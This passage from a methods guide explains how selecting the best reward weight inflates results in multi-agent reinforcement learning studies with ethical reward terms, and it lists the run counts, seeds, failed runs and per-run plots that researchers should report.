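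Picking the best weight also exaggerates its result. Suppose five weights are equally good, each with three runs and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the five averages will be about 3.4 points above the true value by luck. The previous section gives a real example, the drop in the success rate of the selected LOLA settings.

Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage solution. The researcher first tunes the settings on one set of runs, then fixes them and trains again with new seeds, reporting only the second set. Each method needs the same tuning effort. In CRAX, lowering one general learning setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had beaten them. A researcher who tuned only the new ethical term could easily mistake such a gain for an effect of the term.

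Using the same seeds for every method can reduce the number of runs needed, if the researcher analyses the differences between methods on each seed. If results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing roughly halves the number of runs. When agents learn together, small changes early in training may destroy the correlation, and pairing then saves few runs.

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers have the compute for enough runs to rank methods reliably, and argue that rankings can't show why a method works. They recommend also running controlled experiments on how a method works. For ethical reward terms, the previous section's test, which freezes one agent, is an experiment of this kind.

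### What to report

Readers can judge a claim about an ethical term if the researchers provide the following:

- **The number of training runs**, separately from the number of evaluation episodes, with a label for every ±. The smallest difference that matters should be set before the runs begin.
- **A point for every run**, beside any mean, so that readers can see any clusters.
- **Individual return and violations for each run, on the same plot.** An average return of 30 with two violations could come from runs that all look like that, or from one half that returns 40 with four violations and another half that returns 20 with none.
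- **Every failed run**, including those that crashed or never learned a legal move. If the researchers exclude any from the averages, they should give the number and the rule for excluding them.
- **The seeds**, and whether every method used the same ones. If so, the differences for each seed belong in the results too.
- **Every weight tried**, how many runs each one had and how the researchers chose among them. The final test should use new seeds and a weight fixed beforehand.
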